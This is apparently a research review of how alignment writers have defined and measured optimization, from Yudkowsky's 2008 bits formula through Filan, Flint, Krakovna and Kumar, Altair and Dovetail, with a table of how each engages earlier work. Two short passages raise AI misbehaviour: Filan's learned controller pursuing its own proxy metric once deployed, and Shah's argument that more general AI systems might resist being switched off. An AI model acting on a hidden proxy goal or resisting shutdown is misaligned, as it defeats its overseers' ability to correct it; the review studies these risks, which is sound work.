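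When outcomes are uncertain, an ordering alone often cannot rank two gambles, as Altair had noted in his comments. The post considers turning the ordering into numbers, using Altair's version of Yudkowsky's formula to score each state in bits. An agent's score is then the expected total of these numbers, possibly with later ones discounted, so the best optimizer is simply the agent that collects the most reward in expectation. The post concludes that this casts doubt on whether it is useful to define optimization by an ordering.

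The 2023 counterexample applies to this conversion. With three equally likely outcomes, an agent rewarded in these bits prefers a 50/50 gamble between the best and worst to a guaranteed middle outcome, even if the middle is nearly as good as the best. The conversion supplies the missing distances between outcomes based on how rare each outcome is by default, so they need not match how much anyone cares about the differences. Yudkowsky has also kept to orderings. LessWrong's definition of optimization, which he last edited in May 2026, still describes an agent's preferences by how it "orders the predicted outcomes".

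## What came of defining optimization by how a system behaves?

The measures that grew out of the 2008 formula score results but don't identify which things in the world are optimizers. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, worried about that question in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018). Filan imagined a programmer who uses machine learning to select a controller, a neural network that takes in observations and chooses actions, by keeping whichever one earns the most reward. Unknown to the programmer, the winning controller searches for actions that score well on its own metric, which has so far correlated with reward. Once deployed, it might act on that metric in ways that lead to unwelcome outcomes. Filan wanted a definition of optimization that people could check against a program's source code before running it.

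Yudkowsky's test is whether it helps to describe a system as pursuing a goal. The test doesn't work for someone who has the source code, because they can compute what the program will do step by step, and a goal adds nothing to the prediction. Filan also rejected a family of definitions in which he included Yudkowsky's. Under these, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than if the system had been absent or had acted randomly.

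A bottle cap meets that condition. It keeps in the bottle water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, but it is only a rigid object that some optimizer designed. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggested the example in conversation. Filan admitted that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap, because "rigid object" is a simpler description of it than any that gives it goals. Filan was uncomfortable with this answer, since a program that optimizes badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its code, should presumably still count as an optimizer.

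Filan's other example, his liver, avoids the problem because a liver has no simple description. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything it could do instead that would make him much richer. His liver is therefore optimizing his bank balance under the rejected definitions. It seems more accurate to say that it detoxifies blood and makes proteins.

Readers suggested fixes to the definition. One pointed out that optimizers had produced both the bottle cap and the liver, and suggested calling each of them "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan replied that natural selection would then be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader would have required a sensor, a choice of at least two actions, and a link between them that tends to raise some quantity. That would exclude the cap, which senses nothing, and the liver, which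 senses blood but not bank accounts. Filan thought a good definition should refer to the algorithm's internal workings. For instance, he could tell that gradient ascent is an optimization algorithm because each step improves its objective a little. Reviewing the post later, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had developed such a definition, and that the post had not started a fruitful public conversation.

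One comment suggested a different approach, using the example of a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in a narrow range of circumstances, but this one would stay on even if people worked hard to remove it. On this view, the caps differ in how many circumstances, including hostile ones, each can cope with, and we can describe that difference without looking inside them.

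### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint (2020) turned this idea into a definition in *The ground of optimization*. The definition applies to a closed physical system that includes both whatever is optimizing and whatever it acts on. The configuration space is the set of all arrangements the system could be in. Some of these form the target set. A larger set, the basin of attraction, contains the arrangements from which the system tends to evolve into the target set. The system is an optimizing system if it keeps heading for the same target set after being disturbed on the way.

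Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts with an estimate of 1 and computes the function's slope there, which is 4x(x² − 2), or −4. It then moves the estimate downhill by a thousandth of the slope, to 1.004, and repeats this until the slope is almost zero, at about 1.41421356. Suppose someone halts the program halfway with a debugger and overwrites the estimate with 3. The program continues from 3 and still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or print something wrong if someone overwrote a variable while they were running.

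Flint took the basin to include every number the computer can represent, but some of those numbers fall outside it. With his step size, starting from an estimate of −1 leads to minus the square root of two. Starting from 0, the program stops at once because the slope there is zero. Starting from 23, each step overshoots by more than the last until the numbers are too large to handle. Almost any positive estimate below about 15.87 leads to the square root of two. The mistake doesn't damage the definition, since Flint held that every basin has a rim, but it shows that finding the rim can take some calculation even for an eight-line program.

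A building site fits the same pattern. If builders are sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, the contents will tend toward an arrangement that includes a house. The builders will replace a few missing walls, but if the atoms are scrambled thoroughly enough, no builders remain and the tendency is gone. Flint called this the death of an optimizing system, and described an existential catastrophe as the same thing happening to life on Earth.

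Billiard balls in motion were his main example of a system that does not optimize. If one ball is moved a few inches, they all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite is less chaotic, but after a push it follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one.

Flint proposed three ways to compare optimizing systems:

- Robustness is the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system without changing where it ends up, and how large a disturbance it can absorb along each.
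- Duality is the extent to which the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly. A tree does not, because it grows toward its full size without any one part being in charge.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells can send the robot's vase to another place, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. To give a tree leaves of another shape, one would have to edit the DNA in all its cells.

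Adding a part to a system can make it more robust in some ways and more fragile in others. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier stops it. With a robot there to lift it over barriers, the ball reaches the bottom in many more circumstances, so Flint called the combined system more robust. But one flipped bit in the robot's memory could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. The ball and valley alone have no such weak point. Flint offered no formula for weighing the added dimensions of robustness against those of fragility.

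Yudkowsky's 2008 formula identifies optimization by how improbable the final state is, while Flint used whether the system would still have got there after a disturbance. Flint thus based his definition on repeated success from different starting points, which Yudkowsky had looked for but left out of his formula. Flint's definition also doesn't require an agent whose preferences rank the outcomes. Altair noted that Flint's approach, by considering every trajectory the system could follow, avoids the need to compare the world with a version from which the optimizer has been deleted. That comparison is the normal way to credit an optimizer with a result, but an algorithm for making it would probably need some way to detect agents first.

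### The bottle cap and the liver again

Flint gave two reasons why a capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system. He took both the basin and the target set to be the arrangements with all the water inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin. And a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

A commenter tested this with a special cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. Suppose the bottle is in a sealed room that contains some water vapour. Each molecule outside will eventually hit the cap and pass through, until all the water is in the bottle. If the basin includes only arrangements with the water already inside, this bottle fails Flint's definition, as an ordinary one does. If the basin also includes arrangements with water elsewhere in the room, the bottle meets the definition, although neither the bottle nor its behaviour has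 changed.

The obvious repair is to define the basin as the set of all starting arrangements that lead to the target, instead of letting the analyst choose it. Then, as one would want, of the two caps only the special one has a basin larger than its target. That makes Flint's second reason the important one.

The definition's dependence on a choice of target is harder to remove. Water in an ordinary capped bottle settles at the bottom again after the bottle is shaken. If the target is water lying still at the bottom, and the basin is every way it can slosh around inside, the bottle is an optimizing system for the same reason as a ball in a valley. The cap adds robustness, because knocking over an open bottle spills the water. Flint's billiard balls also qualify if the target is "every ball at rest". Their final positions are unpredictable, but they always stop, and the target is a tiny part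 of the space of positions and speeds. The commenter noted that a satellite in low orbit, slowly brought down by air drag, tends toward being burnt debris on the ground. So each of Flint's examples of a system that does not optimize does optimize under some other target, and his definition has no rule for choosing targets.

Flint answered that the question about the liver wrongly assumes that one part of a system does the optimizing. A person with a healthy liver, together with the economy, forms an optimizing system that moves toward a large bank balance. The system would fail without certain parts, but asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Flint recommended no longer treating "optimizer" as a basic concept and asking only about whole systems.

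This removes the counterexample, but Filan had wanted to find out whether one part of a larger program, a controller, was optimizing, and people need to answer the same kind of question about neural networks. Flint's definition also depends on what happens after disturbances, which one usually learns by running the system, and Filan wanted to avoid that.

*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (Filan, 2024) describes an optimizer that fails the test a bottle cap passes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had described people who seem responsible for what they do even though something would have forced them to do it anyway. In Filan's version, he is playing Go well and trying to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so he doesn't count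 as optimizing for a win under the definitions he criticized in 2018, although he obviously is.

Filan thought Flint's definition gets this right, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker. The definition is right about the room as a whole, because the players and the board tend toward a win for Filan's side from many positions, and would still do so if he vanished. But the same is true when Filan daydreams and Shin makes all the moves, so a definition that applies only to the whole room doesn't distinguish the two cases.

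### Is this more than an attractor?

Dynamical systems theory studies how states change over time under fixed rules. An attractor is a set of states that a system moves toward from a surrounding region. Flint acknowledged that his concept is very close to a dynamical system with one or more attractors, but he was unsure whether the theory covers attractors that operate along only some of a system's dimensions. He first said that a satellite in orbit has no target set, but later gave it as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that acts as an attractor. The first statement was correct, because an undisturbed orbit does not draw neighbouring orbits toward it.

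A reviewer of the post argued that the definition adds nothing. The reviewer said that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a push must still be heading for the target, and that attractors that operate along only some dimensions are standard. Both points seem right. That leaves Flint's suggestion that people describe basins by how wide they are in each direction, how easily their targets change, and whether one part of the system keeps the rest on course.

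The reviewer's larger complaint was that the concept omits learning. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, as Yudkowsky's word "cross-domain" had implied. If AI were dangerous because optimizing systems in general are dangerous, the same subject would have to cover pandemics, runaway global warming and the hypothetical collapse of the vacuum in a particle accelerator, which call for very different solutions. Flint had placed optimizing systems between intelligent systems in general and goal-directed agents. His example of an optimizing system that is not an agent was a tree, and the reviewer asked for an example that was an AI.

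In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), Daniel C drew on work with Aram Ebtekar to argue that a whole closed system cannot have a convergent attractor, because the basic laws of physics are reversible and two different states never evolve into the same state. A thousand starting states lead to a thousand end states. In the sealed chamber with the builders, the bricks may start in many places and end in one house, but the information about where each brick lay has to survive somewhere, for instance in the motions of molecules in warm air. If one counts every arrangement of every atom, the target set is as large as the basin.

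Daniel C described three ways to make one part of a system more orderly despite this:

1. Put waste heat into the surroundings.
2. Measure the part and store the results, so that the disorder moves into the agent's memory. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door, works this way. The one-way bottle cap would do the demon's job without a memory, so a real one would have to shed heat.
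3. Use information the agent already has. If its memory holds a copy of ten random bits, the original and the copy together contain only ten bits of entropy. The agent can use the copy to set every original bit to zero, and the total is still ten.

Flint had discussed the second law of thermodynamics, but only its eventual effect, which is that any sealed chamber ends up full of uniform gas. To deal with this, he suggested adding a time limit or assuming an outside source of power. A time limit doesn't help with reversibility, which applies from the first moment, and outside power helps only if heat can also leave. The wording in Flint's introduction does work, because it refers to the configuration of "some part of the universe", but someone then has to specify both the part and the target.

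### A test in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2021), is the most careful attempt to make Flint's terms exact. The Game of Life is an endless grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some small patterns behave like objects. A block of four cells never changes, a glider travels diagonally, and an eater can absorb gliders that run into it and then restore itself. Because many boards can lead to the same next board, the rules are not reversible. A whole board can therefore have an attractor, although a closed physical system cannot.

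Krakovna and Kumar matched these patterns to Flint's examples. A block is like a bottle cap and a glider is like a satellite, so neither pattern is an optimizing system. An eater is like a ball in a valley, because many different arrangements of incoming gliders all end with only the eater left on the board. A hypothetical eater that moved around looking for things to consume would be like the ball with a robot.

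Nothing in the grid marks where an agent stops and its surroundings begin, so they defined an operation that puts a pattern p into a context c, another board, replacing whatever the context had in that place. The result is written c(p). Robustness then has an exact definition:

p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in C, the board c(p) eventually reaches a state in P

P is the set of target boards and C is the set of contexts. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds, which is the repair needed to fix the one-way cap. Disturbances have to be part of the context from the start, for example as a glider on course to hit the pattern a hundred steps later. The authors thought this was an advantage because nobody has to intervene from outside the world, but they said in the comments that it probably leaves out some disturbances.

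A pattern is retargetable if a small change to it produces a pattern that is robust for a different target in the same contexts. Rotating a glider gun, which emits a stream of gliders, can make it fill a different quarter of the board. Changing the input on the tape of a pattern that works as a computer can make it produce a different output. The second example led the authors to suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change to the tape gives the machine a new target, a context that happens to make that change stops it from reaching the old one. Flint had listed the two as separate dimensions, so this conjecture about how they relate was new, but the authors left it as an open question.

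They also had to correct the post, which had originally listed the empty board as an optimizing system because a few stray cells added to it soon die out. They then realized that the same is true of any finite pattern, since stray cells far from it die out just as quickly. They called this result "not very interesting" and removed the empty board from the list.

The block is also a finite pattern, so by the same reasoning it returns to a single target board from infinitely many contexts, as the eater does. To keep the eater and exclude the block, one has to say that the eater's set of contexts is larger. Counting the contexts doesn't show this, because a lone stray cell can be in infinitely many places and there are equally many finite arrangements of gliders. The authors considered other measures of size, such as the number of live cells or the length of the shortest program that describes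 the set, but had not found one that was clearly correct. The definition is therefore exact except for the measure of size it needs to separate its positive examples from its negative ones. Flint's definition has the same gap, since it requires a "small" target set.

One reader was content to let every finite pattern count. Suppose two planets are falling toward each other twenty light-years from Earth. Whatever people on Earth do, the universe as a whole robustly reaches a state in which those planets have collided. The reader suggested that the definition might be missing some notion of independence between optimizing systems that share a world.

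### From Altair's drafts to Dovetail

Altair proposed a measure based on expected utility in 2012 but later returned to orderings. In March 2023 he published several unfinished drafts because he had been working on them for too long and the world was moving too fast. They combine the 2008 score with the theory of dynamical systems. When a system moves from one state to another, its relative optimization is the second state's score in bits minus the first's. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) also defines counterfactual optimization, which is this gain minus the average gain over a set of possible starting states. Suppose there are eight equally likely states and the system always moves up one rank unless it is already at the top. Going from second best to best gains 1 bit. The average gain over all eight starting states is 0.375 bits, so the counterfactual score is 0.625 bits.

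Altair wrote that such measures let people discuss bottle caps much more precisely. But the counterfactual scores of all the starting states average to zero, because each score is a difference from the mean across those states. A valley that brings every ball to the bottom, one of Flint's clearest cases, therefore averages zero, as does a billiard table. The measure can show which starting states within a system do better, but not whether the system optimizes. The only reader to comment was surprised to find bottle caps there and not under robustness, since a cap seems to be disqualified because it stops holding the water in when its surroundings change.

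The draft had a section on robustness that proposed an experiment. It would involve placing a glider gun on an otherwise empty board, flipping one cell, running the board for 1,000 steps and counting the gliders, then doing the same for every other cell. Altair expected most flips either to make no difference or to destroy the gun. He had not run the calculation, and he doubted that any single number could summarize robustness across so many dimensions.

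He proposed finding an optimizer in the same way, by changing cells and seeing which changes stop the optimization. The optimizer is located in the cells where a change stops it. Evolution has no such location, because life would grow back over any square mile that was destroyed. Altair noticed one kind of false positive, in which the altered cells form something like an asteroid that hits the optimizer. Filan's examples produce others. Destroying a person's liver stops the person from earning, so by this test the liver is part of whatever is optimizing the bank balance, as are the heart and the air in the room. In the Go example, removing the person who is choosing the moves makes no difference or improves the result.

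*Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) addresses Hanson's 2008 concern that any outcome counts as optimized if one can choose the ordering of outcomes afterwards. Altair's answer is similar to Yudkowsky's but uses programs instead of messages. He treats a state as evidence of optimization if it has low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can produce it.

This test has the problem that Daniel C described. A version of the second law also applies to this kind of complexity, so the complexity of a closed system's state is very unlikely to fall by much. A state's description can get shorter only for part of a system, and someone again has to choose the part. A salt crystal growing out of a solution would easily pass the test.

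Altair now leads Dovetail, an agent foundations research group that also lists Daniel C as a contributor. Its wiki, which Altair wrote, has the most recent definition in this line of work. The definition, in *Order-theoretic optimization*, uses only an ordering of states and the ordering of moments in time. Dovetail calls a system an optimizing system if its trajectory goes up a given state ordering. The definition uses so little because a theorem with fewer assumptions applies to more real systems, and the group hopes to prove broad theorems and then apply them to particular AI systems. *Our research agenda* explains that the larger purpose is to make the arguments that AI poses an existential risk formal enough to guide what people do about it.

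The definition is simpler than Flint's and excludes less. It involves only a single path, with no basin or disturbances. Any path that never returns to an earlier state goes up an ordering that ranks states by when the system reaches them, so whether a path counts as optimization depends on which ordering is used. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* gives the example of gas spreading through a container, which climbs an ordering by entropy. Flint had considered the universe running down toward maximum entropy and concluded that it was not an optimizing system, or only an extremely weak one, because almost every possible state is already close to the target. An ordering alone contains no information about how many states lie near the top. Dovetail acknowledges that comparing the strength of two optimizing trajectories requires something more, such as probabilities or a utility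 function.

Dovetail's *Defining optimization* states that no formal definition of an optimizing system is accepted, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". One of the four hard cases it lists is the trivial target, in which whatever happened was the goal. Dovetail doesn't regard this as a serious threat, but thinks a good definition has to deal with it. Another is the attractor. Most definitions count a ball rolling into a pit as optimizing, and Dovetail accepts this, adding that the more interesting optimizers are agents. This partly answers Flint's reviewer, but a definition of agents would still have to distinguish them from pits.

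The third case is ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over the whole space of states. Such a system does not stay in any small target set forever, so optimization in it can only be temporary. This was the reason for Flint's time limit. The last case is Filan's bottle cap. Capping a bottle is a small change that greatly limits where the water can go, but few people would call the cap an optimizer. Dovetail lists this case without a solution.

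The ball in the pit is also a point of disagreement with Yudkowsky. The May 2026 version of his definition on LessWrong's wiki still treats optimization as a viewpoint people take on a process when it helps them predict the outcome. His example is a ball on a complicated mountain. The way to predict where it will stop is to follow the slope beneath it from moment to moment, and it may well get stuck in a pit halfway down. Assuming that it will find a quick route to the bottom gives the wrong answer. With the chess program Stockfish, as with Deep Blue in his 2008 post, assuming a win does help predict the outcome. He therefore counts Stockfish as more of an optimizer than the ball, even though a person could in principle know the program in more detail.

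## How much does each proposal use the ones before it?

Yudkowsky and Dovetail disagree about how much a rolling ball optimizes, but both of their definitions, and most of those proposed in between, go back to the 2008 posts. Several writers have cited the 2008 measure and then reinvented it, so this common origin doesn't show that the proposals build on one another.

### Repetitions of the 2008 measure

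*A universal score for optimizers* (2018), a LessWrong post, opens by asking for pointers to any earlier version of its idea. The post credits Yudkowsky with the intuition that optimization power is the ability to produce solutions high in a preference ordering. It aims to turn this into a number, so that one could say that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. The number is the negative logarithm of the fraction of available actions that would have done at least as well as the one taken. If every action is equally likely by default, this is the formula Yudkowsky had published ten years earlier.

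The author also rediscovered a problem with the measure, which is that an agent's score can rise when it just repeats the same choice. Suppose an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 each round, receives that many points, and always picks 8. In one round, three of the ten choices do at least as well, so the agent scores 1.74 bits. Over two rounds it gets 16 points, and 15 of the 100 possible pairs do at least as well, so it scores 2.74 bits. A third round brings the score to 3.57 bits. A reader of the 2008 post had already noticed that scores add up this way when a robot solves the same puzzle twice, and in 2012 Armstrong discussed this as a property the measure shares with entropy.

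One commenter replied with a string of links, each labelled "previously". The author thanked the commenter and wrote, "I should have done more research before writing this up", but after a quick look still saw no good solution to the repeated game. Another commenter proposed solving it by taking the default from randomly generated programs instead of random actions. A short program that picks 9 every time has a fixed probability of being generated and beats the agent over any number of rounds, so the agent's score can never exceed the number of bits corresponding to that probability.

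AlexMennen raised a third objection in the thread. One agent can choose between utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, and takes 0.9. Another can choose between 0, 0.1 and 1, and takes 0.1. The first seems to have done much better, but their scores are equal. This is a simpler version of the complaint Armstrong made in 2012 with his example of ten trillion units of utility. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also used the second best of three outcomes as its motivating case, five years after AlexMennen's comment.

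The 2018 post did add a suggestion for estimating the score of a strong chess program. Yudkowsky had offered no method for cases like this, where random sampling fails because a randomly chosen strategy is almost never as good as the program's. If an even stronger player is available, one could use it to deliberately sample good strategies and then correct for the bias.

In *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, the LessWrong user DragonGod stayed closer to the original and listed the differences. DragonGod measures the "work" an optimization process does in moving from one state to another as the second state's score in bits minus the first's.

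The same quantity appears as relative optimization in Altair's introductory *Draft* of March 2023, but neither writer mentions the other. DragonGod also noted that "power", as physicists use the word, would mean work divided by time or some other resource. Dovetail's wiki now follows the physicists' usage, with "optimization power" meaning optimization per unit of time, whereas in the 2008 post it means the total. Dovetail acknowledges on the wiki that the terminology "has not yet settled down".

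DragonGod's comparison with earlier work is useful but partly mistaken. DragonGod claims as one contribution that the measure doesn't assume a uniform probability distribution, but Yudkowsky hadn't assumed one either. He asked for a prior measure describing the unoptimized probabilities, and counted outcomes only in the simplest case. DragonGod also thought that calling the quantity "work" seemed to dissolve Armstrong's objections. The name does help with Armstrong's complaint that the number is a poor guide to a system's power, but not with his objection about the ten trillion units of utility, because DragonGod's measure still depends only on how outcomes rank.

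*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished page on a personal website, takes a different approach. Its author starts from a set of constraints C on a system, such as a lid on a jar, and asks how good the system's state is certain to be after t steps:

inf Φ(τᵗ(f(C))) ≥ p

Here f(C) is the set of states that the constraints allow, τᵗ gives every state that those states could become after t steps, and Φ gives a state's grade. The condition holds if every possible resulting state has a grade of p or better.

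The author rejected Flint's definition in two sentences, calling it "way too lenient" because it counts a ball rolling downhill. But the new condition also counts the ball. If the constraint is that the ball starts somewhere in the valley, and lying at the bottom gets the top grade, the condition holds for any t long enough for the ball to settle. A capped bottle of water also meets it. The author presents robust constraint as a basis for a theory of optimization and suspects that the theory will need one set of constraints acting on another, but doesn't work this out, so the ball and the bottle cap remain unresolved, as they were for Flint and Filan.

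The page discusses Yudkowsky's measure at more length, quoting it and objecting that it leaves too much open. For example, it doesn't specify whether the system being modelled includes the agent. If the agent is included, the probabilities already reflect whatever it is going to do. Armstrong raised nearly the same difficulty in 2012, though the page doesn't mention him. He pointed out that the default is supposed to describe worlds without the optimizer, but the result comes from a world that contains it, so someone has to decide which world without the optimizer is "the same" as the one that came about.

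### Four levels of engagement

These cases show that it isn't enough to ask whether one proposal cites another. Engagement can be graded at four levels:

- Absent: the writer does not mention the earlier proposal.
- Mention: the writer names it or links to it, but the new proposal would be the same without it.
- Comparison: the writer explains how the two differ, or considers the same case under both.
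- Use: the writer takes over part of the earlier proposal, repairs it, proves something about it, or argues in detail that it fails.

A refutation counts as use because later readers can start from it.

The table covers fourteen attempts that came after Yudkowsky's. Each offers a general definition or measure of optimization, or tests an existing one in detail. They come from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or people continuing discussions that began there. A series of posts counts as one attempt. The table leaves out definitions of agents and posts that only distinguish kinds of optimizer, such as Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). It includes all the main proposals and a few obscure ones whose authors discussed earlier work, which probably makes the field look better connected than it is. The last column lists only notable absences.

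| Attempt | Use | Comparison | Mention | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (June 2012) | Yudkowsky | – | – | – |
| Altair (2012) | Yudkowsky | – | – | – |
| *A universal score for optimizers* (2018) | – | – | Yudkowsky | Armstrong, Altair |
| Filan (2018) | Yudkowsky | – | – | – |
| *The ground of optimization* (2020) | Filan | Yudkowsky | – | Armstrong, Altair |
| Wentworth (2021) | – | Flint | Yudkowsky | – |
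| Krakovna and Kumar (2021) | Flint | – | – | Yudkowsky |
| *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* (about 2023) | Yudkowsky | Armstrong | – | Altair |
| Altair's drafts (2023) | Yudkowsky | – | – | Flint |
| MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) | Yudkowsky, Altair (2012), Wentworth | – | Armstrong | Flint |
| *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) | Yudkowsky, Altair's drafts | – | Flint | MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel |
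| Daniel C (2025) | Flint | – | – | – |
| *Order-theoretic optimization* and related wiki pages (undated) | Altair's drafts | Filan | – | – |
| *Robust Constraint* (undated) | – | Yudkowsky, Flint | – | Filan, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel |

Some of these grades are matters of judgment. One comparison is only two sentences about a rolling ball, and Wentworth's comparison with Flint mostly takes Flint's example of building a house and describes it as compression. Still, ten of the fourteen attempts use somebody else's proposal, and an eleventh, Dovetail's, develops its leader's earlier drafts, so the table doesn't support a blanket claim that these writers ignore one another.

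However, most of them use only one earlier writer, usually Yudkowsky. Only MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, and *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, use two or more. The proposals use earlier criticisms less than earlier definitions. Versions of Armstrong's 2012 objections reappear in 2018, in 2023 and on the *Robust Constraint* page, but nobody in the table uses his work in the strict sense, and nobody uses the 2023 theorem either.

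*Optimisation Measures*, by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, is the clearest exception to the pattern. It tests the rival measures against one explicit list of requirements, so a reader who disagrees can say which requirement they would drop. Krakovna and Kumar are a different kind of exception, because they made two of Flint's terms precise and found a case where the precise versions gave the wrong result.

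The longest chain of work centers on Flint's definition. Filan found cases that a definition should handle, Flint wrote his definition partly to handle them, and Krakovna and Kumar, and later Daniel C, found problems with it. This work is cumulative, though the two criticisms differ and no one has written a successor to Flint's definition that answers both.

### Where the links run

Pingbacks are a broader but cruder measure. As of January 2025, the list under *Measuring Optimization Power* contained about fifty posts and 27 comments. Seven of the posts were published in the first three weeks or so after it appeared, when Yudkowsky was still working through the subject. The rest were published later, up to December 2024, and include most of the forum posts in the table.

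Links concentrate on two posts, Yudkowsky's from 2008 and Flint's *The ground of optimization*, and just as many posts link to Flint's as to Yudkowsky's. Nearly sixty posts had linked to Flint's by July 2026, only six years after it was published. About half of the thirty or so posts that linked to Yudkowsky's measure after Flint published also link to Flint, so many writers know both.

The other proposals are much less connected. By August 2026, only six posts, one of them published on two forums, linked to Altair's introductory *Draft*. Two were his own later drafts, and of the other four, only *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* was about defining optimization. Among the posts listed as linking to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the only later attempt at a definition is its sequel.

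Several smaller proposals fit the same picture. For these, the lists show which of the two centres a post links to, though a link alone says little about use:

- Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (May 2022), about optimizers that control distant parts of the world, links to both Yudkowsky and Flint.
- Wentworth's *Bits of Optimization Can Only Be Lost Over A Distance* (May 2022), which makes the claim in its title, links to both.
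- *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (August 2022), by Daniel Herrmann, links to both.
- *A new definition of "optimizer"* (August 2021), by the user Chantiel, links to Flint only.
- *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization* (December 2023) links to Yudkowsky only.
- *Cognitive Work and AI Safety: A Thermodynamic Perspective* (December 2024), by Daniel Murfet, links to Yudkowsky only.
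- *Defining Optimization in a Deeper Way* (July 2022), a series of four posts by J Bostock, links to neither.

According to LessWrong's page on optimization, none of Bostock's four posts had received a comment by August 2026, so no reader had publicly pointed out related work there, as one did in 2018. When Chantiel first posted a definition in April 2021, a comment linking to Flint appeared within an hour, and Chantiel's new definition in August also links to Flint. In both 2018 and 2021, comments pointed out related work that an author would normally find through a literature search before publication.

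The link totals overstate how often people used either definition, because many of the listed posts link to one without using it. The posts that link to Flint include the voting results and prize announcements of an annual review, two notices of online talks and a list of grants. One post that links to Yudkowsky is a question about why old posts on the site carry the tag "Personal Blog".

Pingbacks also miss some engagement with earlier proposals. *A universal score for optimizers* discusses Yudkowsky's idea in its first paragraph, but appears in his post's list of pingbacks only because a commenter supplied the link. Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* also needed a commenter's link, because it quotes the definition from the LessWrong wiki. Pages outside the forums, such as *Robust Constraint* and Dovetail's wiki, don't generate pingbacks.

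Private conversations leave even less of a record. Demski's bottle cap and Garrabrant's measure both reached the public discussion through other people's posts. But talking to people doesn't always turn up earlier work. The 2018 post thanks three people for helpful discussions, but its author didn't know that the formula had already been published.

### How people read the earlier proposals

The fullest early use of Flint's definition is in a comment, so it counts for little in the table or in a count of links. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thanked Flint for relating the definition to previous work, and said this had made it much more accessible. Shah then tried to rebuild the main arguments about AI risk using the definition. In Shah's version, a task is an environment and a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that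 target, and the more kinds of task it can solve, the more general it is. Shah argued that as AI systems become more general, they also become harder to disturb, and might resist disturbances such as an attempt to switch them off.

Shah also tested the definitions. Under them, an accounting program counts as an optimizing AI, because together with an accountant it forms a system that tends toward correct accounts. Shah suggested requiring the system to work whatever the human does. An AI that is *trying* to do what its user wants was also hard to describe, since Flint's definition deliberately leaves out trying. Flint gave a partial answer, that an AI is aligned in one sense if adding it to a system that contains a person leaves the target unchanged and only makes the system reach it faster or more reliably. Shah and Flint were finding out what the definition could and couldn't express, and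 few of the later proposals did this with anyone else's definition.

Altair later said that Flint had given him the whole idea of basing optimization on dynamical systems, which is the setting of his 2023 drafts. But none of those drafts appears in Flint's list of pingbacks, and the introductory one doesn't mention Flint. Altair said he had found Flint's framework very insightful, but had then "sort of just melded it into my own overall beliefs", and did not usually ask what the framework itself would imply. He was replying to someone who had gone back to Flint's post and disagreed with what Altair seemed to be saying about it, and he explained that he hadn't meant his remark as a summary.

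This is strong evidence that a post can draw on earlier work without linking to it. But without citations, a reader of the drafts can't tell which ideas come from Flint or where Altair departs from him. Altair did name one difference, that he works with a single deterministic path while Flint does not, but he did so in a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. In the introductory *Draft*, he wrote that the sequence was built on LessWrong's long discussion of optimization. He referred readers to another post for how it related to that work, but the link is a placeholder marked "TODO".

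The same comment thread shows how easily people working on one problem can miss each other's work. Altair listed four of his drafts there in May 2023, about six weeks after publishing them. A co-author of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* answered, "I'd read the first but didn't realise there were more", and asked whether he had stopped working on the approach. Altair had not, though he was no longer editing the drafts. By August, *Optimisation Measures* had taken up at least his main point, giving his case for orderings as a reason why its own project might be misguided.

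Even Yudkowsky's 2008 post, which nearly everyone cites, is often misread. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) claimed that the 2008 post "doesn't directly formalize optimization power", although Yudkowsky describes the calculation in his opening paragraphs. It also asked whether there had been further progress. The 2014 post already discussed Altair's 2012 attempt, yet one reply presented an article by Altair as a discovery. Armstrong had to point to his own criticisms. He added that optimization power was a good informal concept, and better than "intelligence", as long as nobody took it too literally.

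In the 2023 thread, a reader criticized Yudkowsky for measuring optimization relative to a utility function. A coauthor replied that Yudkowsky had used a preference ordering, and that this was "half the reason we did the project in the first place". The reader's main objection was sound. Suppose one of two adjacent buttons brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though it is no harder to press. Legg and others had raised similar cases with Yudkowsky in 2008.

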